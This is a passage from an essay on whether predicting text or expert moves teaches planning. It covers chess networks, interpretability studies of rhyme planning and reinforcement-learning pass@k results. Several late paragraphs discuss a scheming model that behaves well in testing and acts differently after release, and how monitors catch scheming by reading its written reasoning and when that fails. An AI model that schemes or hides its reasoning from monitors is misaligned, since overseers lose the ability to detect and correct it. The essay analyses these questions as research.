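The gains in strength were much larger. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90 per cent of its games against the plain network, a lead of roughly 380 Elo points, and still predicted human moves better than the plain network did.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob et al., 2024) reports the same pattern with a larger network and human opponents. Its system, Allie, has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Allie's input is the list of moves so far and both players' ratings, so it can predict both beginners and experts. It predicts the next move, how long the player will think, and who will win. Maia and several versions of Allie played 7,483 games against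 people on Lichess. The last two columns of the table give the rating that each system's results imply.

| System | Moves matched (%) | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 trials for every move | 55.9 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, more trials where people think longer | 55.9 | 1196 | 2528 |

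Allie without search correctly predicts about four more moves per hundred than Maia, but it is no stronger against the best players. The two versions with search predict moves equally accurately and use the same amount of search on average, yet their ratings against those players differ by 210 points. Each rating is probably based on a couple of hundred games, so small differences mean little, but a 210-point difference is large.

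Playing strength can depend on errors that barely affect prediction scores, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in every 40-move game an expert faces one position where only a single move avoids defeat, and she always finds it. A network gives that move a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise predicts her perfectly. Its top guess is still right, so its match rate doesn't fall. Its prediction loss rises by 0.32 bits on that move, or 0.008 bits per move over the whole game. But if the network plays by sampling from its probabilities, it misses the move and loses in one game out of five.

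Search improved Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above. The requirement claim implies that it should, since these players do the most planning. Over all players, search raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Part of Allie's shortfall may come from a lack of data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that the number of available human games limited the network's accuracy, and that doubling its size hardly helped. Strong players' games are also relatively rare. But blitz favors a predictor without search, because people make most blitz moves in under five seconds. According to Jacob and colleagues, search helps prediction more when players have longer to think. This fits the early version of the requirement claim, which applied only to long tasks.

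Allie's search added no chess knowledge except the rules. Its estimates of who was winning came from the same network, which had learned them from the results of human games. The network therefore contained enough knowledge for play at 2500, but a separate program was needed to plan with it. *Matilda* (2026) similarly uses a fixed network trained on human play to guide a search.

### One forward pass in place of search

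A network might instead learn to do the work of a search within its layers. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well this can work in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and chooses the move with the best predicted evaluation.

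The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and people tend to resign lost games that a program would play on. The network's style probably also contributed to the gap. Chess masters who studied its games found that it took risks that worked against people, and that most of its losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder.

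These results show that a network can play chess very well without search, but they don't show that it can learn to do so from an agent's moves, because the training data included Stockfish's evaluations of moves that no sensible player would make. Documents on the internet don't come with a score for each way they could have continued.

In a smaller experiment, closer to ordinary prediction, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 9 million parameters to predict only Stockfish's best move. It matched that move in 56.7 per cent of new positions. Another network of the same size, trained on about as many examples, learned Stockfish's evaluations of positions and matched its best move 58.5 per cent of the time. In a tournament the second network was 257 points stronger. Ruoss and colleagues think the main reason is that a best move contains much less information than an evaluation, and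 suspect that predicting Stockfish's full distribution over moves would nearly close the gap. The program that played the second network's moves also did one step of planning for it, by running it on the position after each legal move.

Even the rich data didn't make search unnecessary. In the researchers' tournament, the largest network had a rating of 2299, while the Stockfish that had evaluated its training positions had a rating of 2711. Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, two engines that learn by playing against themselves, were also weaker without search. Leela's network was rated 2292 when it chose its moves in a single forward pass and 2858 with search, and AlphaZero's was rated 1777 and 2470.

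Changing the rules slightly makes memorised patterns less useful. In Chess960 the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so opening theory doesn't apply. The 9-million-parameter version of Ruoss and colleagues' main network had a rating of 2054 against programs in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a larger set of such tests on a network trained to copy expert moves. The tests include four kinds of unfamiliar board and full games of both Chess960 and Horde, a variant that also changes what one side has to achieve. The paper's more hopeful conclusion, given in its title, is that such a network can recombine what it has learned. Both results can be true, since a network may handle each piece correctly on an unfamiliar board and still be much worse at finding good plans.

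Accuracy on chosen positions can also be a poor measure of playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that extra training on chess puzzles raised the accuracy of a network without search from 93.85 to 96.80 per cent but lowered its playing strength by 258 points. With that drop, it scored about a fifth of the available points against the version without the extra training.

### Looking ahead inside the network

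Leela's network, unlike Ruoss and colleagues' main one, learns by predicting a planner's choices. An earlier network plays games with the help of a search, and a later one learns to predict the share of trials the search gave to each move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer version, BT4, used one forward pass per move and won all five games against a person rated over 2100.

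Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of planning in a chess network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who plans this sequence considers the rook's move to h4 before moving the knight. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the activity for h4 affects its decision about the knight.

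The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity for one square into the network's run on the original position. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the player's second move would land, the probability of the right first move fell by an average equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the square where the first move lands and the square the researchers had changed, even the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 per cent.

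The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple probe predicted the player's second move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

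This is the best evidence from games for the requirement claim, because the network was trained to predict a planner and learned to look ahead. But Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network failed, so they don't know how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also tested for look-ahead only along a single line, not whether the network compares several. Cruz (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025) found signs that it considers alternatives and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, though this varies greatly between positions. Leela learned from the results of a search, so none of this shows that a network trained on human moves, such as Allie, also looks ahead.

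Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Of these puzzles, 87 per cent involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead. When the researchers adjusted its activity to weaken its bias towards safe play, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

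Sacrifices usually fail, so a preference for safety helps predict the move in most positions. In these puzzles it led to wrong predictions, because the search that Leela learned from would have given nearly all its trials to the winning move. Training on prediction had produced both the look-ahead and the preference that overrode it, so a network can have a skill that its output doesn't show.

### Outplaying the players

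In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a network can play chess better than everyone it learned from. They trained 50-million-parameter networks on the text of Lichess games between players below a certain rating. The text didn't include board positions, ratings or the rules. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform those players.

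The effect depends on how a program picks moves from the network's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. The networks surpassed the players whose games they were trained on only at low temperatures.

The researchers' proof explains why. With enough data, the network's probabilities become the average of the players':

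f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x, and k is the number of players. If each move in each position has a fixed value, then choosing moves with the average probabilities gives an expected score equal to the average of the players' expected scores, which can't exceed the best player's. Always choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote, which can score higher than any of the players. Suppose five players face the same five positions and each makes one mistake, in a different position. In every position, four of the five players choose the right move, so the vote gets all five positions right.

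If most of the players make the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote. Edwin Zhang and colleagues think this is roughly what happened to the third network. Random slips often explain why a player rated 1000 does worse than one rated 1500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Zhang and colleagues also found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which fits this explanation, although they could measure variety only in positions that occur in many games. Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions, which is expected if it mainly removes occasional blunders.

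Other models trained to imitate players show the same limit. Jacob and colleagues noted that, at low temperatures, the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate, while the strongest doesn't. When Allie always made its most probable move for a player rated 2500, it performed at 2260 against opponents at that level. That was 124 points better than when it picked moves at random according to their probabilities. But choosing the most probable move is like taking a vote among the players, which can't supply a calculation that few of them got right.

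This result gives limited support to Sutskever's idea that a network could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone wiser. The network becomes better than anyone in its data, but only by avoiding mistakes that most of them also avoid. Edwin Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a network can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model could surpass its sources: skill denoising, which is the voting effect, skill selection and skill generalisation. The paper studies all three with simulated experts who each know a different part of a body of facts, and finds that several kinds of variety in the data help a model to surpass them. This setup is closer to a language model's situation, since a language model learns from specialists in thousands of fields.

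### From games to prose

In these experiments, networks learned a great deal about chess by predicting expert moves. Allie without search was about evenly matched with people rated up to 2100. It fell further behind as its opponents' ratings rose above that level, although it predicted moves almost as well as the version that played at 2500. If "low loss" means the loss that good predictors reach, the claim that predicting an agent requires its capabilities is therefore too strong for chess. The claim may still hold for the last small reduction in loss, since adding a planner improved the prediction of strong players' moves.

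A chess board shows both players everything relevant to choosing a move, whereas a writer usually knows things that the text never mentions. A predictor that can't see these facts may gain little from planning well. Jacob and colleagues also tested games that hide more from players than chess does. In Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, search made play much stronger and predicted people's moves about as well as imitation did, or better. In a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, where players choose their moves at the same time, search made play substantially stronger but predicted people's moves only as well as imitation did.

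Chess players also have a single known goal, whereas someone predicting a politician's memo has to work out what the politician wants before planning skill is any use, and may get that wrong. The rules of chess specify exactly what position each move leads to, so a simple program outside the network can do the search. Negotiations and frauds have no such rules, so a search like the one that raised Allie's rating from 2136 to 2528 would have to rely on guesses about how people respond.

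A game record includes every move, while a published report leaves out most of the decisions and failed attempts behind it. But people sometimes write down their reasons, which a list of moves never includes, and this could make planning easier to learn from prose than from games. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which learned mainly from general text, matched 53.7 per cent of human moves in Yiming Zhang and colleagues' test, more than Maia did. A version of GPT-3.5 reached a rating of 1755 against other programs in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison. Predicting text can evidently teach a model a skill its developers weren't aiming for, at least when the text records the skill one step at a time.

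## Planning inside the model and reasoning written out as text

*Process vs. Product*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, points out that a language model's training text probably includes the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots. Similarly, the training text includes working programs without the debugging. Someone writing a textbook may stop in the middle of a chapter to reorder the outline or look something up, and the printed book shows none of this.

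The model still gets only one forward pass for each token of the finished text. Suppose an analyst spends three days on a company's accounts and then begins her report "We advise against the merger." If a model can't reach her conclusion in a single pass and assigns "for" and "against" a probability of one half each, its loss on that word is one bit, and the correct word is then part of its input when it predicts the rest of the report.

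The essay also describes a coding tool that Google trained on the edits programmers made as they wrote. Starting from an empty file, the tool first produced a working skeleton and then added features one at a time, much as a programmer would. But the training data contained only the edits, so if a programmer stopped to think for five minutes, the data didn't include those thoughts.

A language model with a planner's competence might plan inside the network, working out where a text is going before it produces the next word. Or it might have learned to write out reasoning the way people do, so that the planning happens in the text it writes. A model can do both, but the balance between them affects when its competence is available.

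### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended "had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had planned the rhyme or looked for one only when it reached the end of the line. They built a more readable substitute for the network, which breaks its activity down into features that each respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

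The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Both the rhyme and the words leading up to it had changed. In another test, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

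Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that this evidence consists of a few examples from one model that outsiders can't examine. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference at a single token of a new poem. Given a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

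Maar and colleagues distinguish forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. The first line was no longer there to show the rhyme, but all the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words in between must have been chosen to lead up to it. The models also planned when answering questions. Pushing a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. The effects were generally stronger in models with further training, but base models showed them too, so training on prediction alone can produce some planning.

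Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more cautious in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest was reliable. When the researchers switched off that model's features for "accountant", it chose "an" less often. Some smaller models could work out how many dogs were left in an arithmetic problem but didn't use the answer when choosing the verb before it, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

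Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets. Pushing the larger models towards a new rhyme changed the last word about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than those in the original line. This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, but the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words before it.

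A rhyme is also fairly easy to plan for, because the first line stays in view. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced a model's activity at the line break with its activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then used the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, although the researchers could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' activity at that point. These two models relied instead on the last word of the first line, which they could look back at whenever they needed a rhyme.

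### How far ahead the models plan

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. Ma and Rui also tried to use the models' internal activity to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, and did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Hanna and Ameisen say that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. The most promising cases they found involved short phrases, such as "in the night".

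A scheming model that behaves well during testing so that it can act differently after release has to pursue its aim over many thousands of tokens and change its methods when circumstances change. None of these experiments found planning close to that. Hanna and Ameisen mention scheming as a reason to study hidden planning, and report little complex planning in the models they tested. But those models are small by current standards, and planning generally improved with size in all three studies of open models, so the results don't set a limit on how well the largest models of 2026 can plan.

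Researchers also use these methods mainly to look for plans to use a particular word or rhyme. A broader goal, such as keeping an auditor away from a second set of accounts, could affect many sentences without determining any word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen suggest looking for such a goal by tracing what causes a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, but few studies have done this.

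There is some evidence that a planned answer can influence text written well before it. Maar and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. When prompts biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote step-by-step explanations that justified it. The answer must have influenced the explanation from early on, although the model stated it only at the end. That span can be much longer than a line of verse, but the plan is simple because it is one answer that the prompt had already suggested.

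*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) argues that models can plan further ahead than they seem to, but that their early plans are unreliable. On this account, a person's prompt is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model starts with a plan based on general expectations about that kind of task. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar, and the plan shifts and then settles.

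In one experiment, two models, Llama and Qwen, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, wrote long lists of guesses at people's heights. The researchers measured how well the models' internal activity predicted the number eight tokens later. Late in the lists, this activity accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's. This is weak evidence for planning because the models always chose their most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text that is easy to predict even without planning. Hanna and Ameisen make a similar point about a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

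In the other experiment, the models continued lists of random numbers. When the numbers averaged 10, the first number Llama added was −1.9 on average, but it was 9.4 when Llama continued a list it had written itself. This fits the theory, but Qwen's first numbers showed no statistically significant difference at any of the seven averages tested, so the theory needs more evidence.

### An equivalence with whole-text models

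One theoretical result seems to promise much longer plans. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare next-token predictors with energy-based models, which score complete texts. An energy-based model turns its scores into probabilities by comparing each text with every other possible text, so it takes the ending into account from the start. Blondel and colleagues prove that any such model has an exact next-token equivalent. The equivalent's score for token y after text s is

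q(s, y) = r(s, y) + log Σ exp q(s + y, y′)

Here r(s, y) is the token's own contribution to the score of the whole text, and s + y is the text with the token added. The sum runs over every token y′ that could come next. Each of those tokens' scores contains a similar sum, and so on to the end of the text. The second term therefore depends on every possible continuation.

Suppose a whole-text model allows three completions of the sentence about financial records, and gives "an accountant" a weight of 6, "a bookkeeper" 3 and "a clerk" 1. The equivalent next-token model has to give "an" a probability of 60 per cent, because "an accountant" has six tenths of the total weight. It can only get this probability right by taking the nouns into account.

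Blondel and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of model have the same lowest possible loss, so a perfect next-token predictor looks as far ahead as a whole-text model. But the proof assumes that the predictor can be any function, as if it were a table with an entry for every possible text, and that training finds the best one. It doesn't cover a network that is too small or training that gets stuck. Computing the table's entries from whole-text scores would be infeasible, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to continue a text for just 20 tokens. Training avoids this calculation by learning from examples, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. The researchers' experiments used tiny models with small vocabularies and short texts.

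Their error bound for real networks depends on the largest error in any context, whereas training reduces the average loss. A model with a low average loss can still be badly wrong about the analyst's recommendation.

Blondel and colleagues conclude that when next-token training fails to teach planning, the training objective is sound but its minimum is hard to reach. This is a reasonable reading of Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, where a better model could have avoided all the loss. However, the claim that prediction requires capability is supposed to apply to networks that people can actually train. The equivalence is also about which texts are likely, and a table could contain the right probabilities without any procedure for comparing plans. The most likely plan may also be a bad one.

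### Single passes and repeated sampling

A transformer's forward pass can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence, because each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens but not the results of higher layers. A longer text adds parallel work, but the longest chain of dependent steps behind a prediction never exceeds the number of layers. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that takes constant time per token can't be reasoning in a principled way. Maar and colleagues reply that models could still plan by rules of thumb, as people do when they speak, and that a rhyme doesn't require much more than that.

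Cleo Nardo points out that people use "GPT" for two different things, which Nardo calls Static GPT and Dynamic GPT. Static GPT is the network itself, and Dynamic GPT is the system that writes text by running the network repeatedly on its own output. Nardo describes a single pass through the network as able to compute only functions that take constant time, and the repeated process as "practically Turing-complete", meaning it could in practice carry out almost any computation that a computer can.

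The repeated process can do much more because each sampled token feeds a result from the top of the network back into the bottom. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens of writing, a chain of dependent steps can be up to 100,000 layers long. Each token carries little information, at most 15.6 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000, but small intermediate results can support a long calculation if they are the right ones. Even when the system could carry out a computation, a trained network will do so only if it has learned to write useful intermediate steps.

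According to *Process vs. Product*, GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3523 by 5573. A model that has to complete "3523 × 5573 =" directly must produce the first digits of the answer before it has written down any working. If the text sets out the long multiplication as a school exercise would, the model first writes 10,569, 246,610, 1,761,500 and 17,615,000, and then adds them to get 19,633,679. It can do each step in a single pass, even if it can't do the whole calculation that way. Today's chatbots can write out the working or run a program.

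For some texts, no amount of training makes up for the limit on each token. Lin, Jaech and colleagues, in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, show that standard language models can't represent text whose next-symbol probabilities are too hard to compute, however much data and computation go into training them. The only exception is a model whose stored parameters grow extremely fast with the length of the text. One alternative they discuss is a model with latent variables, which are quantities that help to produce a text without appearing in it. The analyst's working notes are an example. If x is her published report and z is a possible set of notes, then

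p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z)

A model can easily generate a report by writing notes first and then basing the report on them. But to find the probability of a report that somebody else wrote, it would have to sum over all the notes the writer might have made, and Lin and colleagues point out that this kind of model can't score text efficiently. Ordinary pretraining scores published text directly, so it never requires the model to write the missing notes, even though the model might need them to get the recommendation right.

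### Thinking in order to predict or by predicting

In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its best thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. In the first case, the reasoning happens inside the network and the text is only its result. In the second, the model writes the steps a person would write while reasoning, and reaches the conclusion by following them.

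He proposed a test that compares two ways of forecasting the news. A model can predict a future news story directly, or it can predict what someone would write while reasoning about what will happen. Suppose the story is about whether a central bank will raise interest rates, and the bank raises them. If the model gave that outcome 55 per cent when it predicted the story directly, its loss is 0.86 bits. If its written reasoning led to a forecast of 75 per cent, its loss is 0.42 bits. One case is not enough evidence, but the same difference over hundreds of stories would show that the model forecasts better when it writes out its reasoning than in a single pass.

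A perfect predictor would never gain from writing out reasoning first. Its direct prediction of the story would already use everything in the context, so a person reasoning from the same information could add nothing. If writing out the reasoning improves a model's forecast, its direct prediction must have avoidable loss, some of which the model can remove with abilities it already has. The test therefore measures existing networks, and its result could change as they improve. It also needs care, because a model that predicts a mediocre forecaster will predict mediocre reasoning.

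Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9. The feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Whoever wrote the reference presumably just copied the year, but the model predicted it by addition.

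The same model answers 36 + 59 without writing any working. Internally, it estimates the total, works out the last digit exactly and combines the two. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had learned how to add separately from how people explain addition. So a model's account of its reasoning can accurately predict what a person would say and still be wrong about what the network did.

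Jan Kulveit, who discussed a similar question in 2023, thought GPT-4 had probably discovered some methods because they help to predict what people write, and picked up others because human text already reflects them. Findings since then fit this view. Networks do sums, choose rhymes and look several moves ahead in chess, all within a single pass. But the plans that researchers have found inside language models are short and simple, and models do long calculations much better when they write down the steps.

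To the extent that a model reasons by predicting the text of someone reasoning, it performs competently only when the text it is producing contains competent reasoning. If someone asks a base model for a finished report on a merger, it will probably start with a confident recommendation, because published reports do. If the prompt instead sets up a transcript of a good analyst working through the accounts, the same model may reach a much better recommendation. If the analyst in the transcript is careless, the model will predict careless working and a conclusion that follows from it, and may never compute the better answer.

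The same goes for characters who plot. A spy novel may show its villain being charming at dinner for ten chapters before it reveals her scheme. While writing those chapters, the model can't work out the scheme in text, so any planning it does for her has to happen within single forward passes. Unless it can plan at length internally, she will be a far more capable plotter in a story that includes her diary, where the model can write out her plans.

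Planning is also easier for people to notice when it is written out. Hanna and Ameisen mention earlier experiments in which researchers caught models scheming by reading their written reasoning. This works only when the written reasoning determines what the model does, and the addition example and the study by Turpin and colleagues show that sometimes it doesn't. Nardo adds that even a complete understanding of a single pass wouldn't make a long run of text predictable, because simple rules applied many times can produce very complicated behaviour. Nardo also thinks the repeated process is more likely than a single pass to act like an agent.

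*Process vs. Product* doubted that models would soon be able to talk themselves through complex tasks, and expected them to need specific training to do it. Developers have since trained models by rewarding reasoning that leads to right answers, so what today's chatbots write while working on a problem is no longer simply a prediction of what a person would write.

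## How much competence comes from prediction and how much from reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer can score well even if it resembles nothing anyone has written. The leading chatbots first learn to predict text, and developers now train them further with reinforcement learning. A chatbot's skill at planning is therefore no longer good evidence of what it learned from prediction.

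### Training on success

Most of the dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the known solution, and for a programming task it runs tests. The reward r is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets the score

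A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then pushes up the probabilities of the tokens in the right answers and pushes down those in the wrong ones, in proportion to the scores.

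If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem one time in 1,000 will produce a right answer in fewer than 1 per cent of such groups. This is a reason to suspect that reinforcement mostly brings out what the base model can already do. Reinforcement clearly can create ability in other settings, since AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by reinforcement. But a language model has far more possible answers than a Go player has moves, and answers unlike anything in its pretraining are nearly always nonsense, which earns no reward.

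### Success within k attempts

If reinforcement adds ability, a reinforced model should solve problems that its base model can't solve however often it tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. For each problem they recorded n attempts, counted the c right ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of them include a right one:

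pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are right and k is 3, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three attempts contain no right answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

A reinforced model can do better than its base model on this measure when k, the number of attempts, is small and worse when k is large. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After reinforcement, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, its average chance of success rises from 6 to 45 per cent. With 100 attempts at each, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 93 per cent for the base model and 50 per cent for the reinforced model.

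Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition maths problems and tested it on both those problems and 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
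|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, the single-attempt score rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so the later training probably taught the model a lot about the training problems in particular.

In repeated attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its reinforced version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the reinforced model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those 20. Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement algorithms. With each of them, the reinforced model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. So reinforcement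 had not brought out most of the ability the base model already had.

The researchers then used the base model to predict the reinforced model's answers to two AIME problems. It gave them probabilities about as high as those it gave its own most typical answers, so overall they were not unusual for the base model. But an average over a whole answer can hide one unlikely step that matters, just as the average loss on a detective novel barely reflects how well a model predicts the murderer's name.

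Yue and colleagues also tested one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written solutions, and it beat its base model however many attempts each was given. That training was next-token prediction, so the result supports the idea that prediction can pass on ability, although R1 itself had been trained with reinforcement. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time, in which a model answers once and is told whether it was right. They leave open whether much more reinforcement would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

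### Lucky guesses

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the largest number of attempts in these comparisons, have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and that pass@k counts those answers as correct.

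One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. When only the final answer had to be right, the base model caught up after enough attempts, as usual. When the reasoning also had to be right, the reinforced model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets there was little difference, and on a set with many physics problems the reinforced model was no better. A small language model judged the reasoning several times for each answer, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. Its verdicts may still have been biased toward the reinforced model's tidier style.

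Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. Their base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them, as it was for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems. The base model also caught up in programming, where an answer is unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. The hand checks cover few problems, but together with the programming results they make it unlikely that luck explains the whole pattern.

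Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average, even though the checking program checks only the answer, because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. They assume, however, that the model already reasons soundly in some of its attempts. The proof therefore explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, which Yue and colleagues wouldn't dispute, but not how it could arise where there was none.

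### Longer training and longer tasks

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues made this case in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier studies had covered only one subject, such as maths, and ended before the model had really begun to explore. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the team's longer training kept extending the range of problems the model could solve in some hard programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but that progress levelled off in others. Wen and colleagues add that Liu's team acknowledged some loss on pass@k.

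The old pattern still appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement raised Qwen3-14B's success rate by 2.1 points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent with 64 attempts. Those percentages match 20 and 19 correct answers out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

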